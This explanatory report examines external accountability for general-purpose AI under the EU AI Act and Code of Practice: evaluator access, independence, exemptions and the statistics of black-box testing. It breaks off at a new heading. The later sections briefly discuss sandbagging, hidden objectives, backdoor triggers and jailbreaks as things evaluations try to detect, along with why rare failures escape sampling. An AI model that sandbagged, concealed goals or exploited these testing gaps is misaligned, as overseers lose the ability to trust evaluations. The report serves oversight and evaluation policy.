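# External accountability for general-purpose AI under the EU AI Act: who can check providers' risk assessments, and with what access

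## What risk assessment does the AI Act demand of general-purpose AI?

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages. Most of it concerns particular uses of AI, such as software that scores exams or sorts job applications. A smaller part concerns the large models that many of these products are built on. It requires the companies that develop the most capable models to assess for themselves whether those models could cause large-scale harm in the EU, and to reduce that risk. External accountability here means that someone outside the company can check this work. That could be an evaluator the company hires, an expert appointed by the European Commission (the EU's executive), an auditor, an academic researcher or a civil society group. What any of them can check depends first on what the law requires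 the company to produce.

### Models, systems and providers

The AI Act distinguishes models from systems. A model is the trained component that turns inputs into outputs, and a system is the product people use, with an interface, filters and other software around the model. OpenAI's GPT-4 is a model, while a chatbot that runs on it is a system, as is a bank's customer-service assistant that uses the same model. The Act sorts systems by use into four levels of risk, from banned practices such as social scoring to uses with minimal or no risk, according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview. A model that can write code, summarise medical records and hold a conversation has no single use, so it can't be sorted this way.

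General-purpose AI models therefore have their own chapter. Its current wording covers models that show "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and fit into many downstream products, according to the law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up text of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). As a rule of thumb, the European Commission's *General FAQ* points to models that can generate language, images or video and that took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (FLOP), or steps of arithmetic, to train. The provider is whoever develops or commissions such a model and places it on the EU market under their own name, even if they are based outside the EU. A firm that fine-tunes someone else's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

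### Duties for every provider, and duties for a few

Article 53 applies to all providers of general-purpose AI models. They must keep technical documentation for the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. They must also give documentation to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the two documentation duties, unless the model carries systemic risk. Article 53 does not require providers to assess whether their models could do serious harm.

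That obligation depends on Article 51, which sets out when a model is classified as having systemic risk. In Osborne Clarke's text, a systemic risk is one specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. It has a significant impact on the EU market, either through the model's reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, and it can spread at scale along the value chain. A model qualifies when its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that they do if training used more than 10^25 FLOP, a hundred times the Commission's rule of thumb for identifying general-purpose models. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, either on its own initiative or after a formal warning (a "qualified alert") from the scientific panel of independent experts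 that advises the AI Office.

A provider whose model crosses the threshold, or who learns that it will, has two weeks to notify the Commission. At the same time, the provider may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. If the Commission rejects the argument, the extra duties apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

Article 55 contains those duties, and there are four:

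- evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level, including their sources;
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay;
- protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack.

The second is the risk assessment itself, which the article covers in one sentence, without specifying a method or defining an acceptable result. The scope of the assessment is also not entirely clear, because the sentence includes risks that stem from a model's development as well as its release and use, while Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before release from the Act's scope.

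### How the Code of Practice fills in the method

Article 56 leaves the detail to codes of practice. Independent experts drafted the code for general-purpose models, published on 10 July 2025. The Commission and the AI Board, a body of member-state representatives, have confirmed it as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. Its chapters on transparency and copyright cover Article 53, and its safety and security chapter covers Article 55 and applies only to models with systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, hosts an online edition of that chapter, titled *Safety & Security Chapter*. In an accompanying statement, the experts who led the drafting say they wrote for about five to 15 providers and warn that the 10^25 threshold could soon cover hundreds of models. They urged the Commission to update the threshold, but the Act as amended in July 2026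 keeps the same number.

The chapter prescribes a process that a provider must complete before it places a model on the market. It starts with identification. The provider lists the systemic risks its model could pose and writes scenarios for how each could come about. Four risks must always be on the list:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, meaning that the model helps someone cause an attack or accident with such materials;
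- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model;
- cyber offence, meaning that the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks;
- harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour, aimed at large populations or at high-stakes decision-makers.

The provider then analyses each risk. It gathers background information (research literature, incident records, forecasts), tests the model, works out how harm could occur, and estimates the harm's probability and severity. The estimate may be a word such as "moderate", a cell in a matrix, or a range of percentages and euros. To decide whether the risk is acceptable, the provider compares the results with tiers it defined in advance. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and at least one must be beyond what the model has reached. A provider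 might set a cyber tier at the ability to break into a well-defended company network without human help. The comparison must include a safety margin in case testing did not bring out the model's full abilities, the model improves after the assessment, or someone gets around the safeguards.

If the risk is unacceptable, the provider must restrict, withhold or withdraw the model as necessary, add safeguards, and repeat the process from risk identification. The provider also runs lighter tests throughout the model's life, at trigger points it sets by time, compute or stage of development.

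The provider sets its own risk tiers and decides how much risk to accept. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, sees the main protection in fixing these criteria in advance, because the provider then cannot loosen them just before a launch. This protection is limited, since a provider may still revise the criteria if it records how and why in a changelog and sends the new version to the AI Office within five business days. An outsider checking the assessment therefore has to examine both whether the criteria are defensible and whether the provider measured the model against them honestly.

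### The Framework and the Model Report

Two documents contain most of what an external checker would want to read. The first, the Framework, describes how the provider manages systemic risk across all its models. It sets out the risk tiers and the reasons for them, the safeguards each tier will require, and the trigger points for lighter tests. It also estimates when a model will pass the highest tier reached so far and states who in the company is responsible for what. The provider must finalise the Framework at least two weeks before release and reassess it at least every 12 months.

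The Model Report covers one model, or several closely related ones. Its core is a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable, together with the conditions under which that justification would fail. The provider also sets out the supporting evidence. In the Future of Life Institute's edition, the drafters ask for all evaluation results relevant to the risks, with the method and scoring, and at least five randomly chosen inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that a reader can judge the results independently. The report also describes the safeguards and their limits, and includes any available reports from external evaluators, the outside people or organisations that tested the model.

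The AI Office receives the Model Report by the day of release, without redactions except where national security law requires them, while the public receives at most a summary. A provider acting in good faith can send the AI Office an interim version by that day and the rest up to 15 business days later. It must update the report for its most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, it will release a more capable model within a month, or the model is "similarly safe", meaning it poses no more risk than a model already assessed.

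Providers also report serious incidents after release. They have two days to file a first report after learning that their model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

### Who has signed, and since when the duties bind

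Signing the Code is voluntary. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies and organisations that have signed all of it, among them Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and it is not on the list.

A company that does not sign the Code has the same duties under Article 55, but it must show "alternative adequate means" of compliance, and the Commission assesses whether they are adequate. Until a European harmonised standard exists, signatories may rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance. This is somewhat weaker than the "presumption of conformity" that CSET describes, a term the Act reserves for harmonised standards. The Code also matters for companies that do not sign it, because it gives the Commission an obvious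 benchmark for judging their alternatives.

The duties have applied since 2 August 2025. For the first year the AI Office treated signatories who had not yet implemented everything as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the rules, including through fines. Three weeks after that date the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with additional questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk, as the lawyer Andreas Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into compliance.

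The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and of AI systems in very large online platforms and search engines. Exceptions apply in fields such as law enforcement and finance.

### Assessment, evaluation, audit

Risk assessment, model evaluation and audit mean different things, though people often use the terms interchangeably. In the Code, risk assessment is the whole process of identifying risks, analysing them and deciding whether they are acceptable. Model evaluation is one technique within that process. It tests what a model can do, what it tends to do, or how well its safeguards hold. The Code's glossary does not define "audit", but an audit checks a company's claims, processes or compliance against stated criteria.

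Outside testing, even when excellent, can leave most of a risk assessment unchecked. An evaluation might find that a model solves 60% of a set of laboratory troubleshooting problems. In the risk assessment, the provider must then judge whether a model with this score makes a biological attack materially more likely, and whether to release it anyway. An auditor would check whether the provider ran the tests it promised in its Framework, tried hard enough to bring out the model's abilities, and then applied its own risk tier.

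Under the Code, the provider reviews its own Framework every year, checking whether it is adequate and whether the company has adhered to it. This review is the closest thing the Code has to a regular audit. Commitment 8 asks for someone to assure the board that risk management is adequate, but it calls for external assurance only "as appropriate" and third-party auditors only "if available". The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) is a legal analysis of that commitment with a checklist for providers.

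### What an outside check needs

Who does the checking matters because assessors differ in their access to the model and their independence from the provider. A company that assesses its own model has the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the training data and every internal memo, but it also has a commercial interest in releasing the model. An evaluator it hires may see the model before release, while there is still time to change something, but the company chooses the evaluator and negotiates the terms. Although a university group with no contract has no obligation to the company, it can usually study only what any paying customer can, and only after release. Experts whom the Commission appoints work for the regulator, and their access comes from the law.

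For any of these outsiders to hold a provider to account, their check has to meet five conditions: access, competence, independence, publication and consequences.

Access means seeing the evidence behind the provider's conclusion. Testing only the public product shows how its filters behave, but little about what the model could do for someone who gets past them. Under the Code's rules on monitoring after release, providers therefore give selected external evaluators the version with the fewest safeguards. Checking the whole assessment also requires documents, but providers send the full Framework and Model Report only to the AI Office.

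Evaluators' competence is easy to underrate because a poorly run test can make a model look safe. If evaluators prompt a model badly or give it poor tools, it fails the task, and the failure looks the same as a real lack of ability. Checking biological risk also requires people who can interpret laboratory results. The regulator needs competent staff too, and the drafting chairs backed a call for 100 staff in the AI Office's safety unit.

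Under the Code's definition, an independent external party must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the provider and must reach its conclusions free from the provider's control. Payment for the work itself is the hard case, because an evaluator that relies on repeat contracts has a reason to please the provider even if nobody pressures it.

Publication means that findings reach someone outside the company. They need not always reach the public, and working instructions for a cyberattack should not. But if the provider can withhold bad results or release only the favourable ones, outsiders cannot tell whether a check found no problems or the provider hid them.

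A finding has consequences only if somebody, such as the provider's board, the Commission or a court, has the duty or the power to act on it. Under the Code, a provider must state in its Model Report whether and how external evaluators' input informed its decision to go ahead, so the AI Office can see when a company has set a warning aside. The company makes that decision unless the Commission intervenes.

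## When must a provider bring in outside evaluators, and who qualifies?

The AI Act itself does not require a provider to let outsiders test a model before release. Article 55 requires evaluation and risk assessment but does not specify who must do this, and recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, allows for internal or external testing. The duty to bring in outsiders comes from the Code of Practice, which makes outside testing the default for every model with systemic risk from companies that have signed its safety and security chapter. A company that hasn't signed could argue that thorough internal testing is adequate, though the Commission may well disagree. In the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, an event report of October 2026, the AI Office describes external evaluators as "a key element" of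 risk assessment and traces their role to Article 55 as well as the Code.

### What the Code requires

Under Appendix 3.5 in the Future of Life Institute's edition of the chapter, a provider must ensure that adequately qualified, independent external evaluators test the model, in addition to running its own tests. This applies to each systemic risk separately, so a provider needs outside tests for all four risks on the Code's fixed list and for any other systemic risk it has identified. One organisation may cover several risks if it has the expertise for each.

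The appendix governs the tests in the full risk assessment, which a provider completes before release and repeats if something materially undermines its earlier conclusion. The lighter tests at trigger points during development don't have to meet the same standard, and outside evaluators aren't guaranteed a role in them. A provider could therefore train a model and use it internally for months before an outside evaluator sees it.

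External evaluators must receive the same kinds of support as the provider's own testing teams, which Appendix 3.4 lists:

- access to the model, including, where appropriate, its internal workings and the version with the fewest safeguards;
- information such as the system prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data and past test results;
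- time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests, for which the Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate in most cases;
- computing power for long and repeated runs, enough staff, and engineering help to find bugs or refusals that would make the model look weaker than it is.

Evaluators must also be as capable of getting results out of the model as the attacker in the risk scenario. If that attacker is a criminal group, they need tools and prompting comparable to the group's. The provider may not store or analyse the evaluator's inputs or the model's answers without express permission. Without this rule, a provider could learn the test questions and train its next model on them.

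How much time and access an evaluator gets depends largely on the words "adequate" and "appropriate". The glossary defines "appropriate" as suitable and necessary for assessing or mitigating systemic risk, so an evaluator can argue for more but isn't entitled to a fixed amount. If the provider offers ten days and no access to internals, the evaluator can accept, negotiate or decline. The AI Office can object later, because the provider must either describe the access and resources that external evaluators received in the Model Report or have the evaluators send that description to the AI Office directly.

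### When a provider may do without

A provider may skip external evaluation if it fails to appoint anyone qualified. It must have started looking early, for instance with a public call open for 20 business days, and have promptly notified the evaluators it identified. It must then treat the missing outside test as an extra source of uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable, and justify the omission in the Model Report. The Code doesn't specify how much extra caution this requires. A provider can also "fail to appoint" a qualified candidate because the two sides could not agree on a fee or on the right to publish, so the wording covers more than a shortage of evaluators.

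The other exemption, for similarly safe models, will probably matter more, since companies release upgrades far more often than entirely new models. It depends on comparing the model with a "safe reference model", which must either have gone through the full assessment, with its Model Report submitted to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the chapter came out in July 2025. The provider must know the reference model well, which the Code assumes if the provider developed it, and must have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

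Under the date rule, a provider can compare its new model with an older one that was never assessed under the Code. This is of little use to the companies with the strongest models, which are now well beyond those of early 2025. But a smaller provider could avoid outside testing if its new model is roughly as capable as one of those early 2025 models.

### A worked case: the upgrade

Suppose a provider released Model A in March 2026 after a full assessment that included outside tests. By December the provider has an upgrade, A.1, built on the same underlying network. Further training has made A.1 better at programming and able to work unattended for longer. The company wants to know whether it needs external evaluators for biological risk and for cyber offence. The scores below are invented.

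| Benchmark | Model A | A.1 |
|---|---|---|
| General ability | 78% | 79% |
| Biology relevant to weapons | 61% | 61% |
| Cyberattack skills | 47% | 52% |

Before any comparison, the provider decides whether the upgrade needs a new assessment. It must finish that assessment and update the Model Report before releasing a deliberate change that materially alters what the model can do. If it considers the change immaterial, it can release the upgrade without doing either. Even in a new assessment, it need not repeat earlier work that is "still appropriate", so it might argue that it can still rely on last March's outside tests.

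Assume the provider accepts that the change is material. Model A qualifies as the reference model, and A.1 has to pass three tests for each risk.

The provider first asks whether it can reasonably foresee a materially different way for harm to occur. It sees none for biological risk. Cyber offence is less clear, because a model that works alone for longer might let one person run an intrusion that used to take a team. The provider could treat that as a new scenario or as the old one made somewhat easier.

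The provider then compares benchmark scores. All of A.1's scores, on general ability and on the specific risk, must be no higher than Model A's, within a negligible margin of error. The provider may disregard a minor increase that doesn't materially raise the risk. On biology, only the general score has moved, by one point, and the provider can plausibly call this noise. On cyber offence, it has to decide whether a five-point increase is minor, which depends on how much the increase affects the likelihood of a serious attack. An outside evaluator's view would be most useful on this question, but the provider answers it alone when deciding whether to bring one in.

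The provider also picks the benchmarks. The Code requires them to be relevant, light-weight and at least state of the art, which leaves a wide choice. A report on safety benchmarks by the JRC, the Commission's research centre, describes the field as still in development. A test that has become too easy makes the comparison nearly worthless. If Model A already scored 98%, A.1 cannot score much higher, even if it has gained other capabilities.

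Finally, there must be no known differences between the models that could foreseeably lead to a material increase in risk. The longer unattended work is a known difference, and the provider again judges how much it matters. Because only known differences count, a provider that hasn't looked very hard for them can meet this condition more easily. To correct for this, the Code requires a safety margin wide enough to cover measurement errors and missing information, but the provider sets that margin too.

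A cautious provider would exempt A.1 from outside testing on biological risk and hire evaluators for cyber offence. A less cautious provider with the same scores could exempt it from outside testing on both risks and find support in the wording. For a similarly safe model, the provider also doesn't have to give outside evaluators free access after release or publish a summary of the Model Report. The Model Report must still justify the comparison, which the AI Office can challenge, but outside researchers may never learn that the provider relied on the exemption.

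The Code does not settle whether A.1, once exempted, can become the reference model for A.2. If it can, a series of minor increases could produce a model very different from the last one an outsider tested. If a reference model loses its status, for instance because an incident shows that its risks were not acceptable, the provider has six months to find another or carry out the steps it skipped.

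### How the duty survived the drafting

The European Commission published the first draft of the Code on 14 November 2024, the second on 19 December and the third on 11 March 2025. The drafters revised the text after each round of comments, and a survey on the first draft drew 354 responses. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* made "External risk assessment" a separate commitment, number 16, and listed it among the governance duties next to incident reporting. The third draft kept it as Commitment II.11, with one measure for assessment before release and another for assessment after.

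By then it had become perhaps the most disputed measure in the Code, according to *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (Soder and Oueslati, 2025), a position statement from the think tank interface. Companies wanted it to be optional. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, proposed that the Code merely encourage outside assessment before release, and only when the model posed additional risks compared with existing models, the provider lacked the expertise to assess those risks, and the provider could find qualified assessors.

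The final text of July 2025 kept the duty. Its exemptions resemble two of the conditions in that submission, since a provider may skip outside tests if its model adds no risk or if the provider cannot appoint a suitable evaluator. The drafters did not accept the condition about expertise, so having expert testers in-house does not exempt a provider. Soder and Oueslati had proposed an exemption only where a four-week search found no qualified assessor, with none for similarly safe models. The final text gives the example of a public call lasting 20 business days, which is also four weeks.

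The duty also became narrower. External assessment no longer has its own commitment. The rule on tests before release moved to a technical appendix on model evaluations (Appendix 3.5), and the rule on access after release became part of the measure on monitoring. In March 2025 Soder and Oueslati understood third-party assessment to include an independent review of the provider's risk management as well as tests of the model. Appendix 3.5 covers only the tests, so an evaluator can meet it in full without assessing whether the provider's risk tiers are sensible or its safety margin is wide enough.

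### The objections from industry

*Key Considerations* makes the legal objection that the duty goes beyond the Act, citing recital 114, which lets the provider choose between internal and external testing. This is a reasonable reading of the Act, but the objection is weaker against a voluntary code, because a provider that dislikes the duty can decline to sign and show compliance in another way.

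The submission argues against compulsory outside assessment on practical grounds. It says that the science of evaluation is young, few outside experts can assess systemic risk at the model level, and nobody has settled the criteria for a valid external test, so a requirement would occupy scarce safety staff for uncertain benefit. It suggests looser cooperation, such as outside contributions to internal tests or rewards for people who report flaws.

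Soder and Oueslati also start from the lack of settled methods but draw the opposite conclusion. Without such methods, whoever runs the tests has wide discretion, and a company with a product to launch has a reason to use it in its own favour. They cite Enron, Wirecard and Boeing, where profit motives undermined internal checks. They also point out that EU law already requires third-party assessment of medical devices and machinery, and yearly outside scrutiny of very large online platforms.

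Platforms are a better comparison than boilers because the EU required platform audits when that audit market was also young, whereas boiler inspectors can work from long-established standards. But the argument about discretion supports using independent evaluators more than it shows that their tests will be good, since an independent evaluator can still use a poor method.

Soder and Oueslati respond to the shortage of evaluators by arguing that a firm duty creates demand, which brings new organisations into the market. There is some evidence of this supply. The AI Office selected 20 organisations for a workshop on evaluators in July 2026, and experts from 19 took part. These organisations are not necessarily all qualified evaluators, because the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) allowed applicants to qualify through either a record of testing models or influential work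 on AI governance. An organisation that can test for cyber offence may also lack the expertise to test for biological weapons risks.

Soder and Oueslati call the cost of outside evaluation minimal for companies that spend millions or billions on training, but give no figures. For these companies the delay probably matters more than the fee. A provider that began its search only when the model was ready could need 20 business days for the call and another 20 for the tests, about eight weeks. Under the Code, providers should therefore start searching early, which they can do during training. Smaller providers can ask the AI Office for support, and Soder and Oueslati argue that they would gain most from a larger market for evaluators, since they can't hire every kind of specialist themselves. MLex's *AI evaluations should avoid excessive burdens, EU officials say in joint article* (2026) summarises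 a paper in *Science* in which several AI Office officials and independent experts wrote that evaluations should yield meaningful information about risk without overburdening developers.

Security is also a concern, because each additional person with deep access to an unreleased model is another possible source of leaks. The Code therefore requires evaluators to have their own information security procedures, and anyone who might obtain unreleased weights to pass a background check. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box* (2025), a paper on how to protect such evaluations, likewise treats outside assessment as indispensable and security as a problem to solve.

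The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI developers, regards outside assessment as a complement to a company's internal work. Under the Code, too, external tests supplement the provider's own. The dispute is over whether the company may decide when outside assessment is worthwhile.

### Who counts as qualified

Under the Code, an external evaluator must have significant expertise in the risk in question, skill and experience in testing models, and suitable information security. It must also agree to protect commercial secrets if its work requires access to them. The Code gives indicative qualifications for individual team members, any one of which is enough: a doctorate, recognised publications or equivalent experience; having developed a published test method that is peer-reviewed or widely used; or three years' work in a relevant field. *Key Considerations* had objected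 that such credentials favour one type of assessor without evidence that they produce better tests.

The requirements can be hard to meet together. A university laboratory may have the best biologists but no secure facilities, while a security firm may have the facilities but not the biologists. Confidentiality can also limit what the regulator learns. The provider has to attach evaluators' reports to the Model Report only as far as existing confidentiality obligations allow, so a restrictive contract could keep a critical report out.

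The Code lets the provider decide whether an evaluator meets these requirements, and the AI Office wants a more consistent way to check. At the workshop on 15 July 2026, it proposed scoring external evaluators on qualification and independence. Qualification covers knowledge of the risk area and the skills to evaluate it, while independence means much the same as in the Code. Participants broadly welcomed the proposal but raised concerns and suggested clarifications, including on how to score financial and management independence. The AI Office replied at the workshop and in a written report published on 21 October. The report sets out its current views, which may change.

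A score could be more useful than a simple pass because it would let the AI Office give less weight to favourable findings from an evaluator with weak expertise or close ties to the provider, without dismissing them entirely. Under the proposal, providers still choose an evaluator before learning what the AI Office thinks of the choice, whereas Soder and Oueslati had asked for an accreditation scheme in which the AI Office would certify evaluators in advance. The workshop covered only evaluators that providers engage, since separate rules apply to experts the Commission appoints.

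### The provider chooses, pays and briefs

The provider chooses and pays its evaluator, supplies the model and background documents, and initially decides how much time and access is adequate. The Code rules out financial dependence but does not limit the share of an evaluator's income that may come from one client. An evaluator that gets 5% of its revenue from a provider can afford to lose the contract, but one that gets 60% probably can't. With so few providers in the market, it is hard for evaluators to spread this risk across more clients.

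The briefing can influence the result even when the evaluator is scrupulous. A team asked a narrow question, such as whether a model can write a certain kind of malware with certain tools, may answer it correctly and miss a larger danger. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*, points out that someone has to decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing. Providers make those decisions, and no rule requires them to disclose that these were choices.

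Evaluators have proposed their own standards. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, covers evaluators who work temporarily inside a company. It calls for evaluators that AI companies neither own nor govern, that do no other significant business with them, and that accept no payment or reward that depends on their findings. Under the letter's conditions, evaluators should keep full editorial control. Companies should also use several organisations and let them say where their conclusions differ, which would make it harder to rely on one friendly evaluator.

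The Forum also has a longer standard for third-party evaluations, AEF-1, with a checklist on conflicts of interest. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) compares it with the rules of medical and scientific journals and finds large gaps. The checklist covers whether evaluation staff work for the provider or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation, but not a job they left a month earlier, a finished consulting contract or an offer they are considering. The journal *PNAS*, by contrast, counts competing interests from the previous 48 months.

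Bak-Coleman gives a recent example. When the non-profit METR assessed Anthropic before its stock market listing, one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job. The checklist recorded "No" for simultaneous employment and had no question that covered job talks. The conflict was not secret, since Bak-Coleman cites METR's own disclosures for it.

Another gap is that AEF-1 bars the provider under test from controlling an evaluator but doesn't expressly bar the provider's competitors from doing so. Evaluators must, however, disclose a competitor's stake. In November 2026 OpenAI named Goodfire, a start-up that studies the inner workings of models, as one of its embedded assessors. Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. The public announcements don't show that Anthropic has any control over the company, and Bak-Coleman doesn't claim that they do. His examples show weaknesses in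 the conflict-of-interest rules, but they aren't evidence that any of these evaluators softened or distorted a finding.

The Code leaves similar gaps. Its definition of independence covers dependence on the provider and its subsidiaries or associates, but does not mention competitors. It calls for "suitable conflict of interest policies" without defining "suitable", and sets no waiting period for former employees. In the Model Report, the provider must explain its choice of evaluator using the qualification criteria, which cover expertise, security and confidentiality. The report need not include what the provider paid the evaluator, how often it has hired that evaluator, or who has moved between the two organisations.

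The AI Office is considering some of these issues for evaluators who work inside a company. The European Commission's *Call for participants* of 27 November 2026, for a workshop in January 2027, mentions cooling-off periods and the rotation of individual evaluators as possible safeguards. It also asks whether public qualification tiers could play a role and whether a regulator should do the grading. These measures could limit the effect of job offers and long relationships, but evaluators would still have an interest in being invited back.

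### Who has the means to evaluate independently

That interest comes partly from the evaluator's need for access to the provider's model, which no conflict-of-interest form can change. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) offer a way to analyse this dependence by separating two kinds of power. Design authority is the power to decide what to test, how to score it and what counts as harm. Infrastructure authority is control over the computing power, data, funding and model access on which the test runs. They then ask on what terms evaluators obtain these resources, whether the resources are good enough for the purpose, and how much independence results.

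Adan and colleagues applied the framework to 12 African evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025. They rated independence as partial in three projects where African researchers designed the benchmarks but depended on outside resources, such as credits from technology companies. No project that controlled only its design rated higher. Only two projects, a speech recognition study in Uganda and a study of sentiment in South African languages, controlled both the design and the resources. Both rated high, though they were constrained by limited funds or reliance on volunteers.

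This result needs some care because the sample is small and Adan and colleagues count the ability to run and repeat tests as part of independence. As they acknowledge, this partly builds the link between independence and infrastructure into their definitions. But the cases show that money and hardware are only part of the problem. The South African team used its university's machines and some rented computing, without external funding. In another project, a study of fetal ultrasound scans, the analysis ran on a single consumer-grade graphics card, yet the African hospitals that supplied the images had no part in the design.

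The pattern also appears in richer countries. Adan and colleagues also examined three joint tests by the government institutes for AI safety and found that the institutes leading each exercise ran the models. Kenya went from annotating answers to designing new tasks on fraud and phishing, but the records show no case of Kenya or Canada running a model. By contrast, the EU's AI Office ran tests that others had designed in the exercise on AI agents.

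None of these were evaluators hired under the Code, so the findings carry over only by analogy. A hired evaluator may have full control over its methods, but the provider controls the model and can decline to renew the contract. In Adan and colleagues' terms, the evaluator has design authority without infrastructure authority. Outside funding would help with salaries and computing power, and they count philanthropic grants as resources the evaluator controls, because a provider can't withdraw them. But a grant can't buy access to an unreleased model. An evaluator with its own hardware can test a model without the company's permission only if the weights are available for download, and by then the company has usually already decided to release it.

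## How much access does a reliable outside check need?

How much access is "appropriate", the Code's term, depends on what the evaluator is looking for. An evaluator can learn most of what they need to know about whether a model gives men and women different career advice by asking it many questions, but could question it for years without finding behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers.

### From answers to activations

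A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through dozens of layers of calculation. The weights determine each calculation, and the activations are the intermediate results for a particular input. The model then gives each possible next token a score (a logit), which the software converts into a probability. The software picks a token, usually with some randomness, and repeats the process.

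With black-box access, an evaluator sends inputs and sees only the text output. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities. White-box access adds the weights and activations. The boundaries vary a little between papers. For example, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) counts reading some activations as grey-box and changing them as white-box.

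Each level of access supports different tests. Black-box access before release is enough to find many dangerous abilities and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get past a model's safeguards, but the result depends heavily on how well the evaluator prompts. Grey-box access makes measurements more precise and, in Charnock and colleagues' scheme, lets evaluators fine-tune the model on their own data, which can bring out abilities that ordinary prompting misses. White-box access adds gradients, which show how a small change to any number inside the model would alter its output. Evaluators can use gradients to search for inputs or internal changes that trigger harmful behaviour. They can also look for activation patterns associated with lying, or with sandbagging, where a model performs below its real ability in a test.

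In *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Stephen Casper and colleagues argue that rigorous audits need deeper access. Charnock and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour). The same year, Sarah Cen and Rohan Alur argued that black-box access was a necessary minimum. The two positions are compatible, but they have different effects in negotiations, because a company can present a minimum as sufficient.

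Later experiments mostly support Casper and colleagues. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) review two. In a 2025 auditing game, researchers gave a model a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team with the weights and training data succeeded, while a team limited to black-box access did not. Because the successful team had both, the game doesn't show how much the weights alone helped. In the other experiment, lie detectors that used activations did only slightly better than detectors that used text.

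Most of the evidence for white-box methods comes from models whose weights anyone can download. According to Charnock and colleagues, no external evaluator had piloted white-box access on a closed model as of January 2026.

### What 1,000 clean answers prove

Black-box testing samples a model's answers, so rare failures are hard to catch. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 queries on average. Each query has a 0.9999 chance of missing the fault, so the chance of seeing at least one failure in *n* queries is 1 − 0.9999^*n*.

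| Queries | Chance of at least one failure |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
| 46,000 | 99% |

If a model gives a dangerous answer to one in 10,000 queries and handles 10 million queries a day, it gives 1,000 dangerous answers daily. An evaluator who runs 1,000 tests on that model will most likely see no dangerous answers. But 1,000 clean answers only rule out a failure rate above about three in 1,000, with 95% confidence.

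This calculation assumes that the queries are independent, but testers often write a few dozen prompts and vary the wording. If the 1,000 queries are 20 versions each of 50 prompts, and all versions of a prompt pass or fail together, the evaluator has in effect run 50 tests, and the chance of finding the fault drops to 0.5%.

The queries also have to represent the use that matters. If the model fails only in Estonian, no number of English queries will reveal it. Someone also has to recognise the failure. A grader that overlooks half of the dangerous answers doubles the queries needed for 95%, to about 60,000.

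A skilled tester uses experience to choose prompts that are likely to make the model fail, rather than sampling at random. If the model fails on one type of prompt once in 100 tries, about 300 queries of that type give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Attackers search in the same way, so a low failure rate in ordinary traffic is weak evidence that the model will withstand deliberate misuse. Finding a failure this way proves that the fault exists, but not how often ordinary users will meet it, and a tester who finds none may have looked in the wrong place.

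Internal access can also change how many samples an evaluation needs. Suppose that, on one particular prompt, the model gives a probability of 0.0001 to the word that starts a dangerous answer. An evaluator with black-box access has to repeat the prompt until the model happens to produce that word, while one who can see the probabilities can read the figure from a single query. Charnock and colleagues therefore expect access to token probabilities to reduce the number of samples needed. This works best for short answers, because a model can phrase a harmful plan in many ways and next-token probabilities don't give the combined probability of them all. They also don't show which prompt to try, though gradients can help with that search.

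Agents carry out long tasks by themselves, so each sample takes a long time to collect. If every test is a one-hour attempt to break into a simulated network, 30,000 tests take more than three years of running time. An evaluator can run many at once, but only with a great deal of computing power.

### Can data or computing power replace access?

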